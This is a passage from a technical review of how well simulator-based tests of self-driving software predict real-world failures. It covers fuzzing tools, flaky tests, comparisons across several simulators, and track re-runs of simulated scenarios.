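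Liu and colleagues recreated two of their scenarios on a closed road, using a vehicle they do not identify for commercial confidentiality. It reacted too late to an emerging pedestrian in 11 of 15 runs and failed to avoid a scooter in 9 of 15. The scenarios can therefore cause a real vehicle to fail, but Liu and colleagues did not report running that vehicle's software through the simulated versions, so the tests don't show whether the simulator predicted the failures. The car in Feng and colleagues' track tests ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. Liu and colleagues list testing manufacturers' own systems as future work.

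### Events that the recordings lack

A realism term learned from recorded traffic scores behaviour by how closely it resembles the recordings. This works well for excluding cars that spin on the spot, but it also penalises behaviour that occurs on real roads but is missing from the recordings.

In SaFeR, the collision rate was 20.3% when the adversary could choose from the 10 most probable moves and 76.1% when it could choose from 20. Raising the number to 50 increased the collision rate to 79.4%, but tripled the difference in speeds from recorded driving, from 0.161 to 0.495. Cui and colleagues describe this as a sharp loss of realism, and it may be, though the difference would also rise if the adversary did something realistic that the recordings didn't contain.

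SaFeR's list of moves is restrictive even before probabilities are considered. Its hardest braking is 5 m/s², while a car on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can brake at about 7.8 m/s². No setting of the generator can therefore produce a lead car making a full emergency stop, which is one of the more common causes of crashes.

Importance sampling has the same problem in a stricter form. If the model of normal driving gives an event a probability of zero, that event gets a weight of zero. The estimated crash rate would then stay the same even if an adversary produced the event and the ego vehicle crashed every time.

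A learned model can still combine familiar moves in unfamiliar ways, and Nie and colleagues argue that SAGE does this. Each of its trajectories has low penalties, yet in some respects their overall distribution is further from the recordings than that of rival methods. Nie and colleagues interpret this as rare but coherent behaviour, although a generator that had drifted away from real driving could produce the same numbers. They can also extrapolate the blend beyond its two endpoints to get more extreme scenes for stress tests, but the recordings are little help in judging whether anyone drives that way in reality.

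Outside knowledge can also supply events missing from driving data. SCENGE's library includes crash types from accident statistics, which a few hundred hours of uneventful driving might never contain. Removing them from the library lowered the collision rate only from 82.0% to 80.5%, so the language model may already have learned about them in training. Either way, these crashes have been recorded. In adaptive stress testing, an expert can assign a small probability to an event that no one has recorded, but the result then depends on that guess.

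In Pal and colleagues' experiment, the adversary and both planners learned from nuPlan. The realism term therefore kept the adversary close to the kind of traffic the planners had learned from, and the attacks still worked. This design can hardly test how a planner responds to behaviour outside nuPlan.

These generators use recordings only to shape the behaviour of road users. Recordings could also be used to check the simulator, for instance by comparing how real and simulated cars slow down. Without such checks, an adversary can satisfy the realism term perfectly while the simulated tyres, brakes and cameras are wrong, and the resulting crash will look as convincing as any other.

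## Failures caused by the simulator, and tests repeated in several simulators

Without testing a real car, engineers can get some evidence of whether the simulator caused a simulated crash by tracing the failure back through the software's logs, rerunning the test, or running it in a different simulator. Each method has found simulator errors, but only of certain kinds.

### Fuzzing a whole driving system

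*Fuzzing*, a technique from software security, generates large numbers of inputs, mutates the promising ones and checks for misbehaviour. For a driving system, each input is a traffic scenario. AV-Fuzzer, a tool from 2020, controls two cars near the ego vehicle. It divides the run into five time slices, randomly changes each car's speed and manoeuvre in each slice, and favours the versions in which the cars come closest to the ego vehicle. It found five kinds of crash, including one in which the ego vehicle hits a car that cuts in.

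Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *DriveFuzz*, describe AV-Fuzzer this way and present a tool with a much larger space to search. DriveFuzz runs in CARLA and also varies the route, the weather, pedestrians and puddles, which are invisible patches of low friction. It works in cycles:

1. It adds a road user or a puddle to the scenario.
2. It makes several mutated versions and simulates each one.
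3. If the ego vehicle collides, breaks a traffic rule or stands still for over 60 seconds without good reason, it saves the scenario as a failure.
4. If nothing goes wrong, it scores how badly the ego vehicle drove, keeps the worst version and starts the next cycle from there.

The score is

$$-(n_{\text{acc}} + n_{\text{brake}} + n_{\text{turn}} + n_{\text{over}} + n_{\text{under}} + c/d_{\min})$$

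where the first three terms count hard accelerations, hard braking and hard turns, the next two count oversteer and understeer (the car turning more or less than the steering asks for), $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance to another road user and $c$ is a weight. Because most of the score concerns the ego vehicle's own motion, the search can home in on failures that involve nobody else, such as losing control on a puddle. To avoid crashes that no software could prevent, DriveFuzz keeps road users apart at the start and limits other cars to 20 mph and pedestrians to 6 mph.

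DriveFuzz found 34 bugs: 18 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent (a simpler driving system that comes with CARLA), and three in CARLA itself. Many of the driving-system bugs hardly depend on the simulator. For example, because of a logic error, Behavior Agent checks only its own lane for obstacles, so it drives into vehicles while changing lanes or turning at a junction.

### Bugs in the simulator itself

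The three CARLA bugs first appeared as ordinary driving failures. In one, Autoware turned left at a junction, ran wide and hit a building. DriveFuzz records all the messages between the driving software and the simulator, so Kim, Jeon and colleagues could replay the run. They checked in turn whether the sensors had read the scene correctly, perception had interpreted it correctly, the planned path was feasible and the commands suited the path. The log showed that Autoware kept steering further left as the car drifted off its path, but CARLA had not applied the commands properly.

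The second bug was in a CARLA map, which listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as a usable lane, and the ego vehicle got stuck behind the tanks. The third was that CARLA occasionally gave inconsistent results.

All three simulator bugs appeared as contradictions inside the simulation: between a command and the resulting motion, between a map and the scene, or between runs. A wrong friction value produces no such contradiction. If a simulated car stops in 14.3 metres on a road where a real one needs 22.9, it has still followed its commands exactly, and its log shows no error. The count of three simulator bugs out of 34 therefore includes only inconsistencies that debugging could expose, and gives little indication of how often the simulator misrepresented the road.

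Some bugs are hard to attribute to either the driving software or the simulator. Behavior Agent lost control after puddles because it kept accelerating while its wheels slipped. DriveFuzz attributes this to missing electronic stability control, a function that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. In production cars, the braking system normally provides that function, so the fault could equally lie with the simulated vehicle for lacking it.

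The same uncertainty affects a more recent campaign on Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Apollo 7.0 in the SORA-SVL simulator. Apollo's planner sorts traffic situations into 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. The team extracted 80 possible transitions between scenes from the planner's code and built tests for 30 of them. They combined each transition with one other vehicle and used a genetic algorithm to vary that vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvre.

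The SafePlanner campaign ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which the team traced by hand to 15 causes. At most 113 of the 520 involved a collision. In the rest, the car got stuck or failed to complete a task such as an emergency stop. In a nine-hour comparison, random testing found four distinct bugs, 40% as many as SafePlanner.

SafePlanner classifies errors into four types, all faults in Apollo, and has no category for errors in the simulator or its maps. At least one of the 15 causes might be such an error. Apollo considers a lane change possible only if the distance between the centres of the two lanes is less than the sum of their half-widths plus a buffer of 0.3 metres. The map gave a lane width of 3.5 metres, which put the limit at 3.8 metres. The measured distance was 3.88 metres, so the planner silently ruled out the change and the car never reached its destination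 lane. This accounted for 50 of the 520 hazardous behaviours.

Kim, Han and colleagues call it a configuration error in Apollo. But Apollo's map is typically converted from the simulator's own map, and they acknowledge that the conversion can lose or garble information, which is one reason they left so many scene transitions untested. If the lanes were really 3.88 metres wide, a correct map would have raised the limit to 4.18 metres and allowed the lane change. The team patched this bug and three others, and the failures disappeared with no apparent side effects. That confirms that the patched code was involved, but it doesn't show whether the fault lay in Apollo or in the map, because a looser limit would let the car change lanes in either case.

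### When the same test passes and fails

CARLA's inconsistent results are an example of *flakiness*, the software testing term for a test passing on one run and failing on another although nobody has changed anything. The driving software and the simulator are usually separate programs that exchange messages. If the computer is busy, a braking command may arrive one tick late. The simulated car then brakes from a slightly different position, the next camera image differs a little, and in a closed loop the difference can grow until one run ends in a crash and the other does not.

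*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several processes running at once) as further causes of inconsistent results. Fixing the random number generator's seed does not remove them. DriveFuzz makes the driving software follow the simulator's clock so that slow rendering does not leave it without data, but it still had inconsistent results.

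Estimates of flakiness vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. Osikowicz and colleagues found potential flakiness in a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

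Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied how flaky tests affect searches, using two open-source simulators and five test set-ups. According to *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023), the study found that flakiness was common and could significantly change the results of randomised search algorithms. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a few runs whether a test is flaky, which would save testers from repeating every test many times.

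Suppose a search tries 10,000 harmless scenarios, and each has a 1% chance of crashing because of a timing glitch. The search will report about 100 crashes, and only about one will recur if the team re-runs each of them once. A search algorithm that builds on its worst results does even worse, because it spends its remaining simulations on variations of a glitch. Flakiness can also hide failures. If a scenario crashes half the time, a tester needs five runs to have a 97% chance of seeing at least one crash.

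*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* discarded flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others, when building its dataset. This makes sense for training a classifier but is risky in a safety campaign. A small delay is most likely to change the result when the car has only a few centimetres to spare, and real vehicles have delays too, so a flaky test may indicate a situation the real car would handle only some of the time.

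Lambertenghi and colleagues treat flakiness as a complication in measuring the reality gap, not as part of the gap. A repeatable simulator can still be wrong. For example, one that always assumes dry asphalt will give the same false pass on every run.

### One pedestrian in two commercial simulators

Repeating a test in a second simulator with different physics is a stronger check than rerunning it in the same one. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, using the commercial simulators PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, a system that warns a driver about pedestrians in a zone ahead of the car but does not brake. In every test, a car drove down a straight, empty road while a pedestrian crossed from the right. A search algorithm chose the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position (two coordinates), direction and speed.

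The team used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that optimises several objectives at once. It minimised the distance between car and pedestrian, the distance between the pedestrian and the warning zone, and the time to collision. They ran 40 searches of 150 minutes in each simulator and obtained 400 scenarios per simulator. All 800 ended in a collision or a near miss, which the team defined as a gap of at most one metre or a time to collision of at most half a second. A scenario counted as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian.

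The search was run separately in each simulator. It found 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC, and a standard measure of search quality showed no significant difference between the simulators. The team then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other one.

| Where the search found the violations | Violations | Still a violation in the other simulator | PeVi detects the pedestrian, still a near miss or collision | Car and pedestrian no longer come close |
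|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

The same pair of simulators gave a reproduction rate of 34% or 90%, depending on which simulator was used for the search. A study that reports the rate in only one direction can make two simulators look almost equivalent or badly mismatched.

Most of the PreScan violations that vanished did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. Their starting positions and speeds were the same, so the simulators must have moved them differently, even on an empty straight road. PeVi detected the pedestrian in 171 of the PreScan scenarios, but it missed the pedestrian in 38 of these in Pro-SiVIC. No scenario changed from a missed detection in PreScan to a successful one in Pro-SiVIC.

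Results from the two simulators also suggested different causes for PeVi's failures, and so different things to fix. Borg and colleagues trained a decision tree on each set of results to find the conditions that best predicted a violation. In PreScan the main condition was a car speed above 68 km/h, whereas in Pro-SiVIC it was the pedestrian's walking direction combined with a minimum walking speed. The only conclusion that held in both was that PeVi failed in every generated scenario with a car speed of at least 72 km/h.

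Part of the disagreement may come from how PeVi was connected to each simulator. It exchanged data with PreScan directly but received messages from Pro-SiVIC every 40 milliseconds, and it missed about a fifth of them. Borg and colleagues ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times, used the most frequent result and concluded that the missed messages had not affected the outcome. They trace some of the differences to the simulated sensors instead. Time to collision, which depends on the sensors, was the least consistent of the three objectives, and the distance to the warning zone was the most consistent. They recommend using more than one simulator and guiding searches by quantities that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internals.

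### Digital siblings

Biagiola and colleagues asked whether two general-purpose simulators together can predict failures in a *digital twin*, a software replica of a particular physical vehicle. The vehicle here is a Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car. The two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, are the "digital siblings". BeamNG models the car as masses joined by springs, so it can bend, while Udacity treats it as rigid.

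The study tested three neural networks, Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, that steer a car along a lane using camera images. The team trained one version of each on ordinary simulator images and another on images that a separate network had made to look like photographs. A search tool called DeepHyperion generated 10,260 winding roads and grouped them into cells by how many bends they had and how sharp the curves were. It keeps the worst result in each cell, which produces a map of different failures instead of many copies of the same one.

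The team ran the roads from each sibling simulator in the other, calculated a failure probability for every cell in each simulator, and multiplied the two probabilities. For roads with three bends and a curvature of 0.25, Dave-2 always stayed in its lane in BeamNG but failed in Udacity, so the product was zero. Dave-2 also stayed in its lane in the digital twin, so combining the simulators' results had removed a false alarm.

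The table shows how strongly each prediction correlated with the failure probability in the digital twin, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Both siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulator images | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur, simulator images | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch, simulator images | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2, photo-like images | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
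| Chauffeur, photo-like images | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch, photo-like images | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The combination did better than either sibling in four of the six cases, but in two of those four the gain over BeamNG was 0.01 or less. For Epoch with photo-like images, it did worse than both. The more dependable benefit is protection against choosing the weaker sibling. The pair beat the weaker sibling in the other five cases, and a tester without a digital twin can't know which one is weaker.

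With photo-like images, the version closer to what a real camera sees, the pair's correlations were all below 0.46, so the siblings' combined predictions explain at most about a fifth of the variation. These correlations measure agreement with the digital twin, which is itself a simulator. An earlier study found the twin's steering angles statistically indistinguishable from the physical car's, but that does not show that the two leave the lane on the same roads.

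### Searching in several simulators at once

The digital siblings method runs a separate search in each simulator and compares the results only afterwards, so each search can end up finding only failures peculiar to its own simulator. MultiSim, the tool in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, runs every candidate road in two simulators during the search. Its genetic algorithm looks for roads on which the car drives about equally badly in both simulators, and gives lower priority to failures that occur in only one.

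The study tested three lane-keeping systems on pairs of simulators drawn from BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, which served as the digital twin for the digital siblings. On one 70-metre road with three curves, the car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. The study counted a failure as valid only if it recurred in all three simulators. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for the digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator.

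Running every test twice takes a lot of computation, so the study also used a classifier, trained to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on, to skip those roads. With the classifier, the search found its first valid failure sooner and found at least as many valid failures on average.

MultiSim's improvement is partly built into the scoring, because MultiSim searches for failures that simulators agree on and the study uses agreement between simulators to score it. The third simulator provides a partly independent check, because the search does not use it. But the study did not test any vehicle outside a simulator, so a 70% rate of valid failures does not mean that 70% of the failures would occur on a road.

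### Reading agreement and disagreement

If software passes a test in one simulator and fails the same test in another, at least one simulator mispredicts what would happen on the road, provided that the results are repeatable and the situation really is the same. In the comparison by Borg and colleagues, PreScan's pedestrian was a man who swung his arms as he ran, and Pro-SiVIC's was a woman in different clothes who pumped her arms like a sprinter. PeVi could have detected one and missed the other on a real street as well, so both results might have been correct in some of the cases where the simulators differed.

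When simulators genuinely disagree, the team knows where to look but not which simulator to believe, and voting does not settle the question. In the wet-road example, suppose two simulators assume dry asphalt and a third has the correct friction. With an obstacle 20 metres ahead, only the third predicts a crash. Under MultiSim's definition that crash is invalid because the other two do not reproduce it, so the search would move away from the correct result.

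A failure that appears in more than one simulator is decent evidence of a fault in the driving software, particularly when the simulators use different physics. But requiring agreement creates more false confidence, because it discards real failures that only one simulator shows. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two simulators independently misses 20% of the failures that would happen on the road. A team that reports only the failures both simulators show would miss 36%, while a team that reports those either one shows would miss 4% but get more false alarms. Biagiola and colleagues required agreement because companies can afford few field tests and should spend them on the likeliest failures. A team deciding whether to release the software has more reason to count failures that appear in either simulator.

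Agreement on a pass is weaker evidence, because simulators tend to leave out the same things. If a simulator misses 10% of real failures, and half of those misses come from something every available simulator omits, then even ten simulators with the looser rule still miss 5%. In the digital-sibling experiments, some of the shared omissions were deliberate. To make the comparison fair, the team gave all three simulators the same plain asphalt road with the same markings, set a top speed of 30 km/h and trained the networks on images from all three. They tested lane-keeping without other traffic or changes in the weather, so a pass in all three simulators is not evidence that the car would keep its lane in rain.

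Passing tests also get much less scrutiny than failures. Borg and colleagues re-ran only the collisions and near misses that their searches had selected. PeVi had worked in PreScan in 171 of these scenarios, and 38 of them became violations in the second simulator. They did not re-run the uneventful scenarios, though doing so would not have revealed an error common to both simulators. Some researchers search for scenarios in which simulators disagree, which could at least identify the conditions under which they differ.

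## Simulated failures re-run on physical vehicles

Unlike a run in a second simulator, a run on a physical vehicle doesn't depend on models of tyres, lidar or pedestrians. But track time is expensive, so engineers can re-run only a handful of the cases that a search tries, and their choice largely determines what they can learn about the simulator.

### The GoMentum tests

Fremont and colleagues re-ran their right-turn scenario with the hesitating pedestrian at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, a version from January 2019. The team had built a detailed replica of the site for the LGSVL simulator from lidar and camera recordings made while driving around it. On the track, a motor-driven platform carried a jointed dummy across the road. The dummy was designed to look like a person to the car's sensors.

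The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so the rule required a gap of only about 0.4 metres between the bumper and the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated tests (2%) broke the rule. The team chose seven cases for the track: two failures (F1 and F2), three passes close to failures (M1 to M3) and two passes surrounded by other passes (S1 and S2). They left out a separate group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian set off late, because those were harder to reproduce with the track equipment.

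The equipment also limited precision. The team wanted the dummy to start when the car came within a set distance, but the platform did not support this, so they started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand. Setup took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
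|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of predicted failures were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of predicted passes, 14 were safe.

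### What 23 runs can establish

If the runs are treated as independent, the exact binomial 95% interval is 24% to 91% for the share of predicted failures that recur and 68% to 99.8% for the share of predicted passes that hold. The simulator's predictions did carry information, because a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if they were unrelated to the track results. But runs of the same case share their settings, so 23 runs of seven cases provide less evidence than 23 independent runs would, and only two of the seven cases were predicted failures.

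The 14 out of 15 agreement on passes is also less reassuring than it looks, because the simulator produced far more passes than failures. About 1,268 simulated tests passed. If one in 15 of those would fail on the track, that makes about 85 failures, compared with about 16 from the 26 simulated failures. The simulator would then have missed about five of every six dangerous cases.

This projection is probably too pessimistic, because ten of the 15 runs came from cases that the team picked because they were close to failures. The five runs of S1 and S2 are more typical of ordinary passes, and all five were safe. But five safe runs rule out only failure rates above 45%, according to the formula for fatality-free miles.

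### Case M3

In simulation, the car in case M3 stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, so it met the required minimum of 2.5 metres. In the first track run it came within 1.94 metres, 3.91 metres closer than in simulation, and failed. The time to collision fell to 0.75 seconds, the shortest in any of the 23 runs.

The transfer rule for robustness values would have needed an error bound $\varepsilon$ of at least 3.91 metres to cover this run. A bound that large would leave all seven simulated verdicts unconfirmed, because the largest passing margin was 3.45 metres (S2) and the two failures failed by only 0.27 and 0.59 metres. The third run of M2, in which the real car stayed 9.6 metres farther away than the simulated one, would need an even larger bound.

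In 17 of the 23 runs, the real car kept a greater distance than the simulated car. M3 is an exception, and so is the first run of S1, supposedly one of the safest cases, where the real car came within 2.79 metres, 0.29 metres more than the limit. A team that compared only averages might miss these exceptions and conclude that the simulator's results are conservative.

It is unclear whether simulator error explains M3. The other two track runs had closest distances of 6.36 and 5.73 metres, within about half a metre of the simulated value, so the same nominal settings led to very different outcomes on the track. Fremont and colleagues list possible sources of mismatch, including GPS errors in the starting position, imprecise triggering of the dummy, incomplete vehicle physics, sparser simulated lidar data and the different computer that ran Apollo in the car. Some of these are simulator errors,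 while others mean that the track test differed slightly from the simulated one.

### Simulating the track runs again

To distinguish between these explanations, the team extracted the actual pedestrian timings from four track runs with accurate GPS logs and simulated each run five times with those timings. The M3 near miss was not one of the four runs.

They used the Skorokhod distance, which allows events to come somewhat early or late, to measure how far the car's real and simulated trajectories differed. The averages for the four runs were 5.05, 5.08, 5.85 and 10.88, in metres or seconds, whichever was larger. The largest average was for the run that ended in a collision. The five simulations of each run also differed from each other, by 1.1 to 3.7 on average. LGSVL is deterministic, so this variation must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

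Even the smallest of the four distances, 5.05 metres, is too large for a guarantee. The simulated car would have to stay more than 7.55 metres from the pedestrian to ensure that the real car stayed more than 2.5 metres away, and it did so in none of the seven cases. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulator was good enough to suggest useful tests but not to support guarantees about the real car. A second measure, which averages the deviation over the whole drive instead of taking the worst moment, gave only 0.9 to 1.4, so the trajectories were fairly close most of the time.

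Correcting the timings also exposed specific errors. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model the slight uphill slope. Apollo also would not start driving in simulation from the real car's starting position, so the team had to move the simulated car.

### Why the car failed

Fremont and colleagues replayed the data from the six unsafe track runs and proposed a cause for each. In the collision, Apollo's perception failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the first run of F2, Apollo's prediction module expected the pedestrian to walk around the car, so moving forward seemed safe. In the other four, including M3, the planner alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking.

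The two unsafe physical runs of F1 had different causes, a missed detection in one and indecisive planning in the other. The study gives no comparable diagnosis for the simulated failures, so it is unclear whether the simulator predicted these faults or only the unsafe outcomes. An engineer who fixed the cause of the simulated F1 failure might therefore leave the detection fault in place.

The count of five also depends on the 2.5-metre limit. The first run of F2 broke it by only 6 centimetres, so a limit of 2.4 metres would have reduced the count to four. Because a car is longer than it is wide, a pedestrian beside it can be within 2.5 metres of its centre without much danger. Fremont and colleagues marked such violations separately from the near-collisions.

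### One scaled car in four test modes

A re-run that disagrees with the simulator doesn't show which part of the simulation was wrong. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, approached this by replacing the simulated parts with real ones in stages, using a small Donkey Car on indoor tracks. They compared four modes:

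- In *software-in-the-loop* testing, the simulator supplied both the car's motion and its sensor readings.
- In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, the physical car drove around the room while motion-capture cameras tracked it, and the simulator generated the sensor readings for wherever the car was.
- In mixed reality tests, the car used its real camera and depth sensor, and the software inserted simulated obstacles into the readings.
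- In the real-world tests, the car, the sensors and the obstacles were all physical.

The first driving system they tested was Dave-2, an end-to-end network they trained on nearly 180,000 images from real laps. The second was a modular system that groups depth readings into obstacles and plans a path around them. The easy course had obstacles on straight sections. The hard course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room, which Dave-2 had not seen in training. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving the track.

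| System and course | Reality | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

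The real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the fully simulated car in 5 of 29, but the two never failed on the same course. All five simulated failures occurred on one course, where the real car had none. Reporting only the totals would hide this mismatch and make the simulator look broadly right, if slightly optimistic.

The simulator was wrong in both directions for the same driving system, Dave-2, which failed only in simulation on the hard course (a false alarm) and only in reality in the new room (false confidence). The samples are small, but they support the false alarm better than the two cases of false confidence. If the failure rates in simulation and reality were equal, a split at least as uneven as five failures against none would occur about 0.8% of the time. The probability is about 8% for four of eight against none, and 10% for three of three against none.

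Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real-world tests on every course. On the modular system's hard course, the kinds of failure also matched (two collisions and two departures from the track). But four failures in eight runs is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%, so the exact match was partly luck.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the cars' paths using the *Fréchet distance*, the length of the shortest leash that would let a dog walk one path while its owner walks the other, with neither turning back. In the fully simulated tests, the distance from the real path was 0.31 to 0.53 metres on the three courses where the verdicts agreed and 1.37 to 3.73 metres on the three where they did not. A tester can't use this difference as an early warning, because a car that leaves the track in only one of the runs will necessarily take a different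 path.

### Was it the motion or the sensors?

The simulated car moved incorrectly. Its left-turn radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres, while its right-turn radius was off by only 0.16 metres. The team suspects that the simulated car was calibrated mainly on right turns. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removes such errors because it uses the physical car's motion, yet Dave-2 still failed all five runs of the hard course in that mode, so incorrect motion can't explain the false alarm.

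The images are the more likely cause. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the simulated camera images scored 0.21 against the real ones and the mixed reality images scored 0.93. Dave-2 had trained only on real images. The difference in images does not explain everything, since Dave-2 completed the easy course and the new room on simulated images without failing. For the new room, Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulator left out the unfamiliar details that confused the network in reality.

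They could test the modular system more directly, because its perception is a separate stage. In an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component to see what changes, they bypassed perception and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. They did this on the hard course, both in simulation and with the real car:

| Source of obstacle positions | Failures in reality | Failures in software-in-the-loop |
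|---|---|---|
| The system's own perception | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| True positions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

When given correct positions, the real car finished every run, so the planner and controls could handle the course and the failures came from perception. In the simulator, the depth readings were so clean that perception never made the mistake. Using correct positions reduced the Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The team couldn't repeat this test on Dave-2 because it is an end-to-end network with no separate perception stage.

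They conclude that the gap in perception mattered more than the gap in motion, but this may hold only for small, slow cars. The car averaged about 0.6 m/s in their forward-driving tests. At that speed, the stopping-distance formula gives 2.3 centimetres on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and 3.7 centimetres at 0.5, a difference too small to change most verdicts. At 15 m/s, the same friction error accounted for the whole 8.6-metre strip of false confidence in the wet-road example.

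The study also ran the driving software on the same desktop computer in all four modes. This made the comparison fair but removed any delay that a slower on-board computer would have caused. In mixed reality, the inserted objects are still simulated, even in tests with full-size vehicles. In the track tests of dense reinforcement learning, for example, the surrounding traffic was simulated.

### Re-running the passes

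Measuring false confidence requires re-running tests that passed in simulation. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (*Mind the Gap!*, 2021) did this with a Donkey Car and its simulated twin on an 11-metre track. They tested Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, the three network designs also used in the digital-sibling experiments. Each had driven 50 laps without failing, both in simulation and on the physical track.

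The team then degraded the camera images during the drive in 19 ways, such as blur, noise, fog and changes in brightness, at five levels of severity. With three networks, this made 285 combinations, and the team drove each one for a lap in the simulator and another on the track. The software altered the images in the same way in both settings, so the "fog" was an image filter, not real fog in front of the lens.

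Simulation and reality had similar numbers of clean laps, 88 and 79, but the car left the track and could not get back in 191 real laps, compared with 152 simulated ones. Stocco and colleagues also gave each lap a severity score, which was higher for failures that came early or that the car did not recover from. The score was the same in both settings for 58% of the combinations, higher in reality for 27% and higher in simulation for 15%.

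They then looked at 86 tests that had passed in simulation. In 25 of them, the physical car left the track, and in 21 of those it did not recover. The false-confidence rate was 29% (95% interval about 20% to 40%). This is the largest such sample among the re-run studies here, though the conditions were deliberately harsh.

Stocco and colleagues also tried to predict which simulated passes were unreliable. During the simulated laps, they ran each image through the network many times with random parts switched off and measured how much the steering command varied. More variation indicates greater uncertainty. Re-running only the passes with above-median uncertainty would have cut the physical tests from 86 to 42 and still caught 21 of the 25 failures. They report 5% missed severe failures, which is four of all 86 passes, but those four are 19% of the 21 severe failures.

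The method detects when the network is close to its limits, not when the simulator is wrong. A network can be entirely confident about an obstacle while the simulator uses the wrong friction, so the network's uncertainty would not have flagged the false passes on the wet road.

*Adversarial attacks*, by contrast, were more damaging in simulation than on the real car. An attack adds one fixed pattern to every camera image, computed to push the steering to one side. Across 36 attack settings, the networks failed 32 times in simulation and 22 times on the real car, and no attack was more severe in reality. Chauffeur failed under eight of its 12 attacks in the simulator and none on the track. Stocco and colleagues think clean simulated images are easier to manipulate than noisy real ones. A search using these patterns would therefore produce many false alarms, while one using blur or brightness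 would be more likely to miss failures.

Each network had two versions, one trained on simulated laps and one on real laps, so a difference in verdicts can come from the separate training runs as well as from the reality gap. The four-mode study avoided this by using one version of Dave-2, trained on real images, but that network then had to drive on simulated images, which it had never trained on. The team also drove each combination only once per setting, so they could not tell a systematic error from variation like that which Fremont and colleagues saw between runs of M3.

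### Comparing the transfer rates

| Study | Simulated failures that recurred | Simulated passes that held |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, full-size car | 5 of 8 | 14 of 15 |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues, software-in-the-loop | 0 of 5 | 17 of 24 |
| Stocco and colleagues, image corruptions | about 180 of 200 | 61 of 86 |

The figures for the four-mode study count the real runs of each combination of system and course for which the simulator had predicted failures or passes. The first figure for Stocco and colleagues is an estimate from two of their tables, whose totals differ slightly.

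These rates depend as much on the choice of tests as on the simulators. In the experiment with corrupted images, the real car failed 72% of laps, so a large share of simulated failures would have recurred even if the simulator had predicted failures at random. In the GoMentum tests, 17 of the 23 runs were safe, which makes agreement on passes more likely by chance. A rate from one study is therefore a poor estimate for a search that picks its tests differently.

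### Rankings that flip

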